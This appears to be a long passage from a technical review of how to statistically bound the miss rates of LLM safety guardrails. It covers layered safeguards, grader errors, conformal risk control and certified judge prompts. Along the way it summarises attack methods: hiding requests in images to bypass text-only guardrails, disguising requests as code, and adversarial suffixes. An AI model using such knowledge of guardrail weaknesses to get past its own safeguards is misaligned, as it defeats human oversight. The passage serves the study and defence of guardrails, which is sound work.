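| Calculation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All prompts independent | 0.57% |
| Each group has a 10% chance of sharing one outcome, and is otherwise independent | 0.63% |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.82% |
| Clopper-Pearson on the effective sample size | 1.09% |

In the beta-binomial model, each group has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The two middle rows have the same ρ but different bounds, so the tester has to state how the misses cluster as well as the value of ρ.

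In this example the shortcut is too pessimistic, but unequal groups can make it too optimistic. The BioFirewall plans have an average group size of 96, so a ρ of 1 gives an effective sample size of three. But one template supplied 97% of the plans, so if the average is weighted by group size, as it should be for the overall refusal rate, the effective sample size is barely above one. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound on the real count and a second bound from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial.

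### Several responses to one prompt

Repeated responses to the same prompt also form a group. Kaur illustrates this with the model card in which Anthropic described Claude 2, its 2023 language model. Four of the 328 test prompts (1.2%) drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact two-sided 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%.

However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur argues that a claim about deployment needs this unreported rate, because users receive responses. The 1,640 responses also cannot be treated as independent trials, because, according to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the responses to it, far above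 the overall rate.

Running a prompt again adds nothing when the guardrail is a fixed rule, because the verdict is the same every time. A prompted judge may change its verdict between runs, so a single run can be misleading. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one response per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of 20 responses 92.5% of the time. More runs improve the estimate for the prompts in the test, but they don't replace testing more prompts. When an attacker adapts each attempt to the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial.

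### When real attacks differ from the test

Even a large set of independent prompts only bounds the miss rate on the distribution they came from. A guardrail might block every harmful prompt in English and allow every harmful prompt in other languages. A test of 520 harmful English prompts would find no misses and give an upper bound of 0.57%, which is correct for English attacks. In deployment, the guardrail's miss rate would equal the share of attacks in other languages, and the test result would be the same whether that share was 40% or 99%.

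Kaur argues more generally that a clean test result places no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment without some assumption that links the test distribution to the deployment distribution. If a system fails on every input in one region and nowhere else, and the test almost never samples that region, the test will probably find no failures. But if the same region makes up nearly all of deployment, the failure rate in use will be close to 100%.

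A linking assumption can be weaker than "the test looks like deployment". If no kind of attack is more than 10 times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment miss rate is at most 10 times the test miss rate, and the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. Alternatively, a developer might assume that 90% of real attacks follow the test distribution and assume nothing about the rest. In the worst case the guardrail misses all of the remaining 10%, so the bound is 0.9 × 0.57% + 10%, or 10.5%. Running more prompts from the same source can't bring this second bound below 10%.

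Kaur measured how far AdvBench and HarmBench are from real use by comparing them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. One similarity measure used the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network's representation of its meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on the measure, and about 0.06 to the real queries.

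That is good evidence that the two benchmarks do not resemble ordinary traffic, but weak evidence about miss rates. Ordinary queries are mostly harmless, so a set of attack prompts should look different from them. A miss rate is the share of harmful queries that a guardrail fails to catch, so the relevant comparison is between the benchmarks and real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic and so could not make that comparison.

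Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, took a more direct approach by writing new attacks. The study tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which put a harmful request in a professional setting such as corporate security testing. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

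These accuracies combine harmful and harmless prompts, and the mix differs between the two sets. Harmful prompts make up 62% of the public set and 93% of the new one. A guardrail that allowed everything would fall from 38% to 7% without getting any worse. Young's totals make it possible to separate the harmful prompts, to within a few points:

| Guardrail | Harmful prompts blocked, public | Harmful prompts blocked, new |
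|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The change in mix therefore doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's fall, though it may explain all of Granite-Guardian's. Granite-Guardian did better on the new attacks but still blocked only about half of them.

The reason for Qwen3Guard's drop is less clear. Its developers may have trained it on the public prompts or very similar ones, though Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove this. Young also wrote the new prompts with particular weaknesses in mind, so 33.8% is not an estimate of accuracy in deployment, and neither is 91.0%. Some of the new prompts are also debatable. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a deployer with a different policy might want to allow that question.

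Developers can look for such drops earlier by training a classifier on all but one of their data collections and testing it on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) sets up this test with 17 collections. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well on a random split just by recognising which collection a prompt came from. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites recent work in which ordinary splits overstated the area under the curve by several points compared with leaving out a whole collection.

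### Grading errors and missing verdicts

A bound also depends on the miss count being right. When testing an output guardrail or a whole system, testers usually use another language model, called the grader, to judge whether each answer was harmful.

If the grader recognises only 69% of the harmful answers that get through, the probability of recording a miss is 0.69 times the true miss rate. Finding no misses on 520 prompts then supports an upper bound of 0.83% on the true miss rate, instead of 0.57%. The opposite error makes a good guardrail look worse. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a perfect guardrail will appear to have about five misses in 520, which gives an upper bound of about 2%.

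In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured several kinds of grading error. They attacked two language models protected by various combinations of seven safeguards and had a grader judge the responses. The grader declined to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 responses, apparently because the text was too harmful for it to discuss. A grader from another developer judged all 240 and found 167 harmful.

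The grader abstained on 3% of responses, and these abstentions were concentrated where the attacks worked. Under the strongest attack, it abstained on 28 of 300 attempts against the unprotected model and on none against the model protected by a guard classifier, which had blocked almost everything. Counting abstentions as harmless would have lowered the unprotected model's attack success rate from 74% to 66% and left the protected model's at 3%, understating how much the guard helped.

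The grader was also inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent it the same text twice, it changed its harmful-or-not label 4.7% of the time. They therefore took the majority of five judgements for each response, which reduces random variation but cannot remove an error that the grader makes every time. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

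To check the graders, one of the two researchers labelled 618 responses without seeing their verdicts. The researcher judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the graders, which caught 69% of the responses the researcher judged harmful. The sample deliberately favoured difficult cases, so 69% is not the rate for the whole test, and labels from a single annotator who is also an author are not definitive. Substituting the human labels raised attack success by up to 6 percentage points per safeguard. That is too small to overturn the contrast between 74% and 3%, but it makes comparisons among the weaker safeguards less reliable, because most of them were within a few points of one another.

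Missing verdicts matter even more when the guardrail itself is the one that fails to answer. Ali and colleagues asked language models to screen 100 protein sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 returned a verdict on only 29 of the toxin sequences, of which it flagged 11, and on 82 of the harmless ones, of which it flagged none. Its error rates depend on what happens to the rest:

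| Treatment of missing verdicts | Miss rate | Over-blocking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 62% | 0% |
| Count them as allowed | 89% | 0% |
| Count them as blocked | 18% | 18% |

A deployed guardrail has to do something when no verdict arrives, so a count that leaves out those cases doesn't describe any real system. The tester should find out what the guardrail does in those cases and count them accordingly. Young's results for Granite-Guardian have the same ambiguity. It blocked 49.9% of all harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so apparently produced no usable verdict, and they count as errors in its accuracy. In a system that blocks whenever the verdict is unreadable, they would be correct blocks.

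### Whose refusals are they?

Testers can count refusals accurately but credit them to the wrong component. Zhang and colleagues separated the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals when they tested WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two models that accept both text and images. They disguised harmful requests, for example as code to complete, and ran 100 prompts in each condition.

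| What the guardrail read | Blocks by guardrail | Refusals by model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the attack in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

Attackers can produce the 0% result by putting the request in an image. In a separate test with undisguised requests, WildGuard blocked all 100 when they were sent as text and none when the same words were sent as images. It also blocked no harmless images. The guardrail blocked no images because it never received them, not because it judged them badly.

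The 99% result cannot occur in deployment, because a real guardrail receives only what the attacker sends. If that included the plain request, the disguise would already have failed. But an evaluator can accidentally give the guardrail the plain request. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to test software that stores the prompt in a single field and so cannot distinguish the attack from the request behind it. They found the same flaw in four other released test programs. Correcting the input for another defence, which rechecks answers to prompts that include images, reduced its largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3.

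Measuring the harm that a guardrail prevents requires a comparison with the guardrail switched off, so even a high share is not enough. On Pixtral-12B, a model that readily answers these requests, image attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail. Two text-only guardrails left the rate at 59% and 61%, and one that could read images cut it to 2%.

If 520 attacks draw no harmful answers from a protected model, the bound of 0.57% applies to the guardrail and that model together. A customer who puts the same guardrail in front of a more compliant model cannot rely on that bound, because the original model may have refused some of the attacks itself.

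### Why miss rates in layers do not multiply

Developers often use several guardrails in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two guardrails each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both miss only 1%. That is correct only if their misses are independent. For two guardrails that judge the same prompts, with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula:

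both miss = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two guardrails' misses. If each guardrail misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 5.5% when φ is 0.5 and 10% when φ is 1, so the second guardrail adds nothing in that last case. Misses can be correlated even when the guardrails work differently. For example, if one attack in ten is in a language neither guardrail can read, and both catch all the others, they miss the same 10% of attacks and the pair's miss rate is also 10%.

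Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on a stack of six safeguards, leaving out the strong guard classifier. An automated attack tuned to each safeguard separately succeeded on between 65% and 75% of 100 harmful requests. Multiplying the six rates gives about 14%, but that also counts the model's own refusals six times, since each rate includes them. A more careful estimate is the share of requests on which the attack had beaten every safeguard separately, which was 47%. When they attacked the assembled stack, the success rate was 57%.

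Most of the correlation came from the requests themselves, because some were easy to get answered whatever safeguard was in place and others were hard. Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs of safeguards. No pair was clearly more correlated than two separate runs of the attack with no safeguard. The researchers therefore found no sign that particular mechanisms share particular weaknesses, but the misses were still far from independent.

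The safeguards' separate over-blocking rates also don't reliably predict the stack's rate. In separate tests on 100 harmless prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal on 60. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had led to a refusal on alone, because some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which alters what the others receive. The dependable way to bound a stack's error rates is to test the whole stack with its layers in the order they will run.

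## Guardrails tuned to a stated miss rate: statistical risk control

The bounds so far apply to a guardrail whose setting is already fixed. A developer can instead start by choosing a tolerable miss rate, then look for a setting that keeps the upper bound on the miss rate below that level. Statisticians call this risk control. The setting can be anything adjustable, such as a score threshold or the wording of a judge's system prompt.

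### From a target to a setting

Risk control starts from the target miss rate α and a failure probability δ, the tolerated chance of approving a setting whose true miss rate is above α. The developer then takes these steps:

1. List the candidate settings.
2. Set aside labelled harmful examples that played no part in building the guardrail or the list. These form the calibration set.
3. Run each candidate on the calibration set, count its misses and compute an upper confidence bound, for example with the Clopper-Pearson method.
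4. Keep only the candidates whose bound is no higher than α.
5. Deploy whichever remaining candidate blocks the fewest harmless prompts.

Suppose α and δ are both 10% and there is one candidate, which misses none of the harmful examples in the test. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 10% would catch all of 21 harmful examples 10.9% of the time and all of 22 examples 9.8% of the time, so the developer needs at least 22.

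*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general recipe. For each candidate, the developer tests the hypothesis that its error rate is above α, and keeps the candidates for which the data refute it. This requires no assumptions about how the guardrail works, only independent sampling from deployment traffic. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate kept meets the target, so the developer can choose among them on any grounds, even using the same data, without weakening the guarantee.

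### Why twenty candidates need more examples than one

A guarantee for all the candidates at once requires a stricter test of each. If twenty candidate prompts each miss slightly more than 10% of attacks, each has almost a 10% chance of catching every attack in a 22-example test. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one of these prompts passed would be about 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so each of the twenty gets a failure probability of 0.5%. A guardrail that misses 10% has a 0.52% chance of no misses on 50 examples and a 0.46% chance on 51, so the developer now needs 51. This number grows slowly as candidates are added, and 1,000 candidates would need only 88 examples with no misses.

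Thresholds allow a more efficient method called fixed sequence testing. The developer tests the strictest threshold first, moves towards looser ones, and stops at the first whose bound is above α. The developer can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The method therefore needs no correction for multiple tests, provided the developer chose the order before looking at the calibration results. It suits prompts less well, because a poor prompt early in an unordered list could end the search before the developer tests a good one.

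The recipe can also control false alarms and misses together, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does for a detector of robot failures. The method accepts a threshold only if the data rule out both an excessive false-alarm rate and an excessive miss rate, and it returns no threshold if none passes.

### Below the target with high probability, or only on average

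Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different guarantee that needs less data. Conformal methods assume that the calibration examples and the next example are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For a guardrail with a threshold, the developer picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

(misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of harmful calibration examples. The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the guardrail misses the next harmful prompt. The method keeps the expected miss rate at or below α, but as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, that expectation runs over the calibration data as well as the new prompt.

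With a 10% target, nine harmful examples are enough for calibration, because (0 + 1) ÷ (9 + 1) is 10%. If the developer sets the threshold at the lowest of the nine scores, the true miss rate averages 10% over many repetitions with fresh calibration sets, but it exceeds 10% in 39% of them. A larger calibration set narrows the spread but doesn't make exceeding 10% rare, because the formula also allows more misses. With 999 examples it allows 99 misses, and the true miss rate still exceeds 10% in nearly half of repetitions. A Clopper-Pearson bound with a 10% failure probability allows only 87 misses.

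Angelopoulos and colleagues' own experiments show the same spread. They calibrated a system that outlines polyps in images of the gut so that it would miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must often have exceeded 10% on individual splits. Some of that spread arises because each miss rate was measured on a finite set of images.

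An average guarantee may suit a company that calibrates hundreds of guardrails and cares about their combined performance. The high-probability version is more useful to someone who deploys one guardrail after one calibration.

Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never miss something a looser one catches. Adjusting a threshold meets this requirement, but rewording a prompt may not. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the requirement isn't met, the error rate can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to procedures whose choice of setting is stable when the calibration data change slightly.

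### Certifying the wording of a judge

Jawad and colleagues apply the high-probability version to prompted judges, where only the system prompt can be adjusted. They use 20% of each dataset to write prompts, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final test.

| Dataset | What the judge should block | Harmful examples for certification | Harmful examples in final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Outside text containing hidden instructions | 903 | 294 |
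| Deepset | User prompts that try to override the system's instructions | 149 | 55 |
| SPL | Answers that reveal a confidential system prompt | 140 | 52 |
| SID | Answers that disclose private data | 889 | 306 |

Their simpler procedure, certified prompt search (CPS), draws twenty random samples from the training data and runs an automatic prompt optimiser on each to get twenty candidate prompts. It then computes a Bonferroni-corrected Clopper-Pearson bound for each candidate. Among the prompts that meet the target, it picks the one that passes the most harmless examples.

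CPS can fail if none of its twenty prompts is good enough. The second procedure, CRISP, uses the results to generate new prompts over twenty rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to allow harmless training examples it currently blocks. The model also rewrites the most promising uncertified prompt to block attacks it currently misses.

This breaks the Bonferroni argument, which needs a list of candidates fixed in advance. CRISP's later prompts depend on how earlier ones performed on the certification examples, so the search could drift towards wordings that happen to suit those examples. Jawad and colleagues limit this with a method called Guess-and-Check:

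- It computes a bound for the new prompt from the training examples. If that bound is above the target, it rejects the prompt without consulting the certification examples.
- Otherwise it also computes the bound from the certification examples. If the training bound is higher, the search receives only the training bound and learns nothing about the certification examples except that the check passed.
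- If the training bound is not higher, the check fails. The search receives the certification miss rate, rounded down, plus a safety margin.

Each check has a limited number of possible outcomes, so before seeing any certification example, someone could in principle draw a tree of every prompt the search might write. Jawad and colleagues divide δ among the branches of this tree, so the chance that any bound in the tree is wrong is at most δ.

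The division makes later checks harder to pass. With δ at 10%, the first check runs at a failure probability of 3.7%, and the eleventh at 0.03% even if all the earlier ones passed. Deepset has only 58 harmful training examples, so at a 10% target CRISP can make at most four checks on it. After that, even a prompt with no training misses has a training bound above 10%.

### What CPS and CRISP achieved

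Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on BIPIA and Deepset, with two OpenAI models as judges and δ set to 10%. Each cell shows the miss rate on the final test, then the benign pass rate.

| Judge and target miss rate | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% | none certified | 2% / 83% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
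| gpt-4o-mini, 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 10% | none certified | 1% / 78% | none certified | 4% / 94% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 20% | none certified | 14% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

Every certified prompt met its target on the final test, as did the two output guardrails, which were tested only with gpt-5.4-mini and a 30% target. On SPL, CPS had a 21% miss rate and passed 78% of harmless answers, while CRISP had an 8% miss rate and passed 60%. On SID, the figures were 15% and 97% for CPS and 22% and 96% for CRISP.

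The final tests are too small to establish all of these targets by themselves. At the 10% target, CRISP had two misses in 55 on Deepset (4%), which gives a 95% upper bound of 11%. The certificate depends on the larger certification set. In a better check of the method, Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and reran CRISP with gpt-4o-mini each time. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 runs at a 20% target and in all 50 at a 30% target. All 99 certified prompts met their targets, with average miss rates of 9% and 15%, respectively. The redrawn samples all came from the same pool, so this check supports the statistics but does not test what happens when attacks change.

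CPS certified nothing in four of the twelve settings, three of them at the 10% target. With twenty candidates, a prompt can be certified at 10% only if it misses at most 67 of BIPIA's 903 certification attacks (7.4%) or 5 of Deepset's 149 (3.4%). The small sample may therefore have prevented certification on Deepset, while on BIPIA the optimiser more likely never wrote a strict enough prompt.

CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all twelve settings, but some of these prompts blocked many harmless texts. With gpt-4o-mini and a 10% target on BIPIA, its prompt blocked 42% of harmless texts, while the CPS prompt blocked 16%. Neither procedure guarantees a minimum benign pass rate. Jawad and colleagues prove only that the chosen prompt's pass rate is close to that of the best certified prompt. For CPS, the difference is at most about 12 percentage points on BIPIA and 22 on Deepset, with a further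 10% chance that this bound fails.

They also tested an attack that the certificate doesn't cover. An attacker could submit up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 malicious BIPIA texts, and succeeded if the gpt-4o-mini judge allowed any version. With prompts from two optimisers that aim only for average accuracy, the judge missed 80% of the attacks, within 40 attempts for one prompt and within 100 for the other. With the CRISP prompt certified at 10%, it missed at most 7%.

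Jawad and colleagues state that the certificate does not cover this case, because it bounds the miss rate only for single prompts drawn from the certification distribution. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and two successes in 30 give a 95% upper bound of about 19% on the success rate. This prompt also blocked 42% of harmless texts.

### Certifying the text instead of the verdict

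*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses similar statistics to control what a language model writes. A guardrail model scores the answer at the end of each claim, roughly a sentence. If the answer scores as too unsafe, the system deletes that claim and the language model writes another. If this keeps failing, the system adds random disturbances to the language model's internal state to get more varied text. The settings include how readily the system deletes a claim. Kang and colleagues certify the settings that, with high probability, keep the average risk below a target.

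They tested the method on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests, after adding suffixes optimised to defeat the models' safety training. The average risk was below the 10% target in every setting they tested. Each answer took about seven seconds, compared with more than 40 for writing ten answers and choosing the safest.

However, the risk in this certificate is the guardrail model's own estimate of the probability that the text is unsafe. If the guardrail gives a harmful answer a 95% chance of being safe, that answer counts as only a 5% risk. Since the same guardrail is also used to choose which claims to delete, the remaining answers may be the ones it misjudges. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certification depends heavily on the classifier's quality. A developer could say that the average risk score is below 10%, but would need independent labels to say that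 fewer than 10% of answers are harmful.

### Empty certificates

A risk-control procedure can keep its guarantee without producing a useful guardrail, for example by certifying nothing. In Jawad and colleagues' theorems, an abstention counts as a success because no bad prompt goes into use, so the 90% guarantee does not mean a 90% chance of getting a certified prompt.

A guardrail can also meet its target miss rate by blocking every prompt. If no threshold qualifies, conformal risk control falls back on the strictest one available. With a 10% target and only eight harmful examples, even zero misses gives (0 + 1) ÷ (8 + 1), or 11%, so the developer would end up with that fallback. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists among the method's assumptions that the most conservative action always meets the target, which for a guardrail means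 blocking every prompt.

Less extreme cases are harder to notice. A guardrail that ignores the prompt and blocks 90% of traffic at random has a miss rate of 10%, which meets a 10% target, but it also blocks 90% of harmless prompts.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much a system must withhold to limit the error rate among the answers it shows. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and at most α of the shown answers may be wrong, the system must withhold at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of all answers. A model that gets 24% of answers wrong must therefore withhold at least 15.6% to meet a 10% target, even if its score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If the score carries no information, the only rule that is always valid is to withhold everything.

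The remedy is to certify usefulness as well. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) jointly bounds the error rate among accepted outputs and the share of outputs accepted. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) uses a similar check. It counted a rule for denying access as sound if the rule denied no legitimate request, but 12 of 113 rules passed automatically because they covered no requests at all. The audit therefore also requires each rule to cover at least one request. For a guardrail certified on its miss rate, the equivalent is an upper bound on its over-blocking rate.

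### What ends a certificate's validity

A certificate applies to one judge model, one setting and one distribution of attacks. Replacing the judge invalidates it even if the prompt stays the same. In Jawad and colleagues' tests, the same unoptimised prompt missed 60% of BIPIA attacks with gpt-4o-mini and 38% with gpt-5.4-mini. On Deepset, the older model missed fewer attacks, 29% compared with 35% for the newer one. Upgrading the judge may therefore make a guardrail worse. Editing the prompt also invalidates the certificate, because the bound applies only to the wording that the developer tested.

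To allow for a change in the attack mix, *CRC-Screen* (2026), a method for spotting hazardous orders for synthetic DNA, adds a term to the conformal guarantee:

expected miss rate ≤ α + distance between the calibration and test distributions

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With a 5% target and a distance of 0.15, the guarantee weakens to 20%. The method estimates the distance by comparing histograms of scores, which requires a sample from the new distribution. A guardrail developer may not have one when a new kind of attack appears.

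Kotte tested thresholds on datasets other than those used for calibration, and the thresholds violated the target in 14 of 16 cases. These were difficult cases because the models' overall error rates on the new data were already above the target. Updating the threshold as results came in did not prevent the violations at any of the seven update speeds Kotte tried.

Over-blocking rates also change with the users. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless first messages from one large collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from another collection.

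New tasks can have a larger effect. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, a calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. That result would normally support a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the false-positive rate. With new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

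## Mathematical proofs about guardrails

A mathematical proof about a guardrail covers every attack in a defined set, so unlike a calibrated guarantee, it doesn't weaken when the mix of attacks within that set changes. The proof's value depends on what the set contains, what the proof assumes, and how many harmless items the guardrail must block for the proof to hold.

### Proving that a classifier blocks a whole region

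The boxes that Kezins and colleagues draw around known harmful prompts are easy to check because of the last step in their classifiers. This step multiplies each number in the prompt's internal representation by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The lowest score in a box is therefore always at the corner where every number with a positive weight is as small as the box allows and every number with a negative weight is as large as it allows, so a tester has to check only that corner.

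An invented classifier scores each prompt using two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero. In the known harmful prompts, the first number runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1. These ranges form a box whose lowest-scoring corner, (1, 1), has a total of 1 and a score of 0.73, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier provably blocks everything in the box. If another harmful prompt is added at (0.2, 0), the classifier blocks it too, with a score of 0.60. But the box has to expand to include it, and the new lowest-scoring corner, (0.2, 1), scores only 0.35, so the proof fails even though the classifier blocks every known harmful prompt.

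Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect toxic language, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew one large box around 10,000 harmful prompts, then several smaller boxes around clusters of them. None of these configurations received a certificate, partly because of empty corners in the boxes, but also because each classifier gave some of the known harmful prompts a score of 0.07 or lower, below every threshold in the study. No box that contains a missed prompt can pass, so running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would have shown that the large box had to fail.

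The study used two thresholds. The balanced one trades misses against over-blocks, and the strict one is low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in an evaluation set. The reported precision and recall give these counts:

| Classifier | Misses per 100, balanced | Over-blocks per 100, balanced | Misses per 100, strict | Over-blocks per 100, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14 | 6 | 0 | 59 |
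| GPT-2 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

No box passed, even at the strict threshold, where GPT-2 blocked 83% of harmless prompts. Finding no misses in 100 prompts is compatible with a miss rate of almost 3%, so some misses among 10,000 prompts were to be expected.

Kezins and colleagues also offer a weaker, probabilistic certificate. They fit bell-shaped distributions to the representations of the harmful prompts and calculate how much of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. At the balanced threshold, this is 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The calculation is exact for the fitted distributions, but they only roughly model where harmful prompts fall, so the percentages are not catch rates. Llama caught all 100 harmful evaluation prompts, which would be practically impossible if it missed 20% of such prompts.

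Even a box that passed would leave many harmful sentences uncovered. Llama's large box contained only 23% of harmful prompts held back from the same dataset, and the smaller boxes reached at most 28%. Kinds of harm missing from the collection get no coverage, so a box built from toxic remarks would not cover weapons instructions. The proof also applies only to the classifier's last step, so it does not rule out an attacker rewording a prompt to move its representation out of the box.

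Larger boxes can cover more harmful prompts, but they can also take in more harmless ones. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the held-back harmful prompts and more than 40 of the 100 harmless ones. A classifier that provably blocked that whole box would also block those harmless prompts.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider a chatbot that should stick to one subject, such as medicine. They prove an upper limit on the probability that it gives a particular off-topic answer, whatever the user types. Because the proof is about answers, they don't have to describe harmful prompts.

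Their method, VALID, uses two language models. A capable general model writes a candidate answer. A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, then calculates how likely it would be to write the same answer, without seeing the user's prompt. The system releases the answer only if the general model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's. Here N is the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words), and a smaller k makes the check stricter. After a rejection the system tries again, up to T attempts in all, and then declines to answer. The central inequality is

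M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y), for every prompt x

where M(y|x) is the probability that the system gives answer y to prompt x, and G(y) is the guide's probability for y.

If the general model's probability of writing y is above 2^(kN) × G(y), the check always rejects y. Otherwise, each attempt produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so T attempts produce it with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This limit does not depend on the prompt, so an attacker cannot change it by rewording the prompt.

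Suppose k is 2, T is 1 and the answer has 10 tokens, so that 2^(kN) is 2^20, or about a million. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1 in 100, G(y) is 10^-20. The system gives that answer with a probability of at most about 10^-14, or one in 100 trillion. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 1 in 4, G(y) is 2^-20 and the bound is 1, which is no restriction.

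The bound applies to one exact text, but an off-topic reply can take an enormous number of forms. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden ten-token answers gives 2^20 times the guide's own chance of writing any of them. The total is useful only if that chance is below one in a million. With 100 tokens and the same k, the factor is 2^200, which no realistic guide could offset.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the total and instead report the largest bound for any single answer in a finite collection of off-topic answers. For example, they suggest that an operator who receives 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year from such a collection needs a bound of about 10^-9. That is about right for each answer separately. If the collection holds 1,000 answers, however, the same bound allows up to about 315 off-topic answers a year in total, so the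 operator would have to divide the target by the size of the collection.

In a test on medical questions, the check could separate on-topic from off-topic answers with an error rate of about 1% in each direction. Certifying a bound of 10^-5 on every answer in the off-topic collection required a stricter setting, which rejected 15% of on-topic answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, the system returned correct answers to 73.4% of questions without the check, 66.7% with a bound of 10^-5, and 47.7% with a bound of 10^-10.

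A response can also be on topic but unsafe. The guide may not distinguish two medical sentences with similar wording and opposite meanings, so dangerous advice that uses medical vocabulary can pass. And because the guide does not take the question as input, a tax chatbot could release "Once a year" in reply to a question about how often to shower. The inequality holds against every attacker because the guide does not use the prompt, so this weakness comes with the guarantee.

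### Lower bounds on risk

Some papers that use the language of proof still rely on sampling for their safety claims. Nazeri and colleagues study the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Their lower bound is exact, but their upper bound is the Clopper-Pearson limit computed from a sample of answers at the usual confidence level.

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its possible answers form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri and colleagues search the branches most likely to turn harmful and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. A poor search gives a smaller sum, but the sum is always a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer because the unexplored branches can only add to it.

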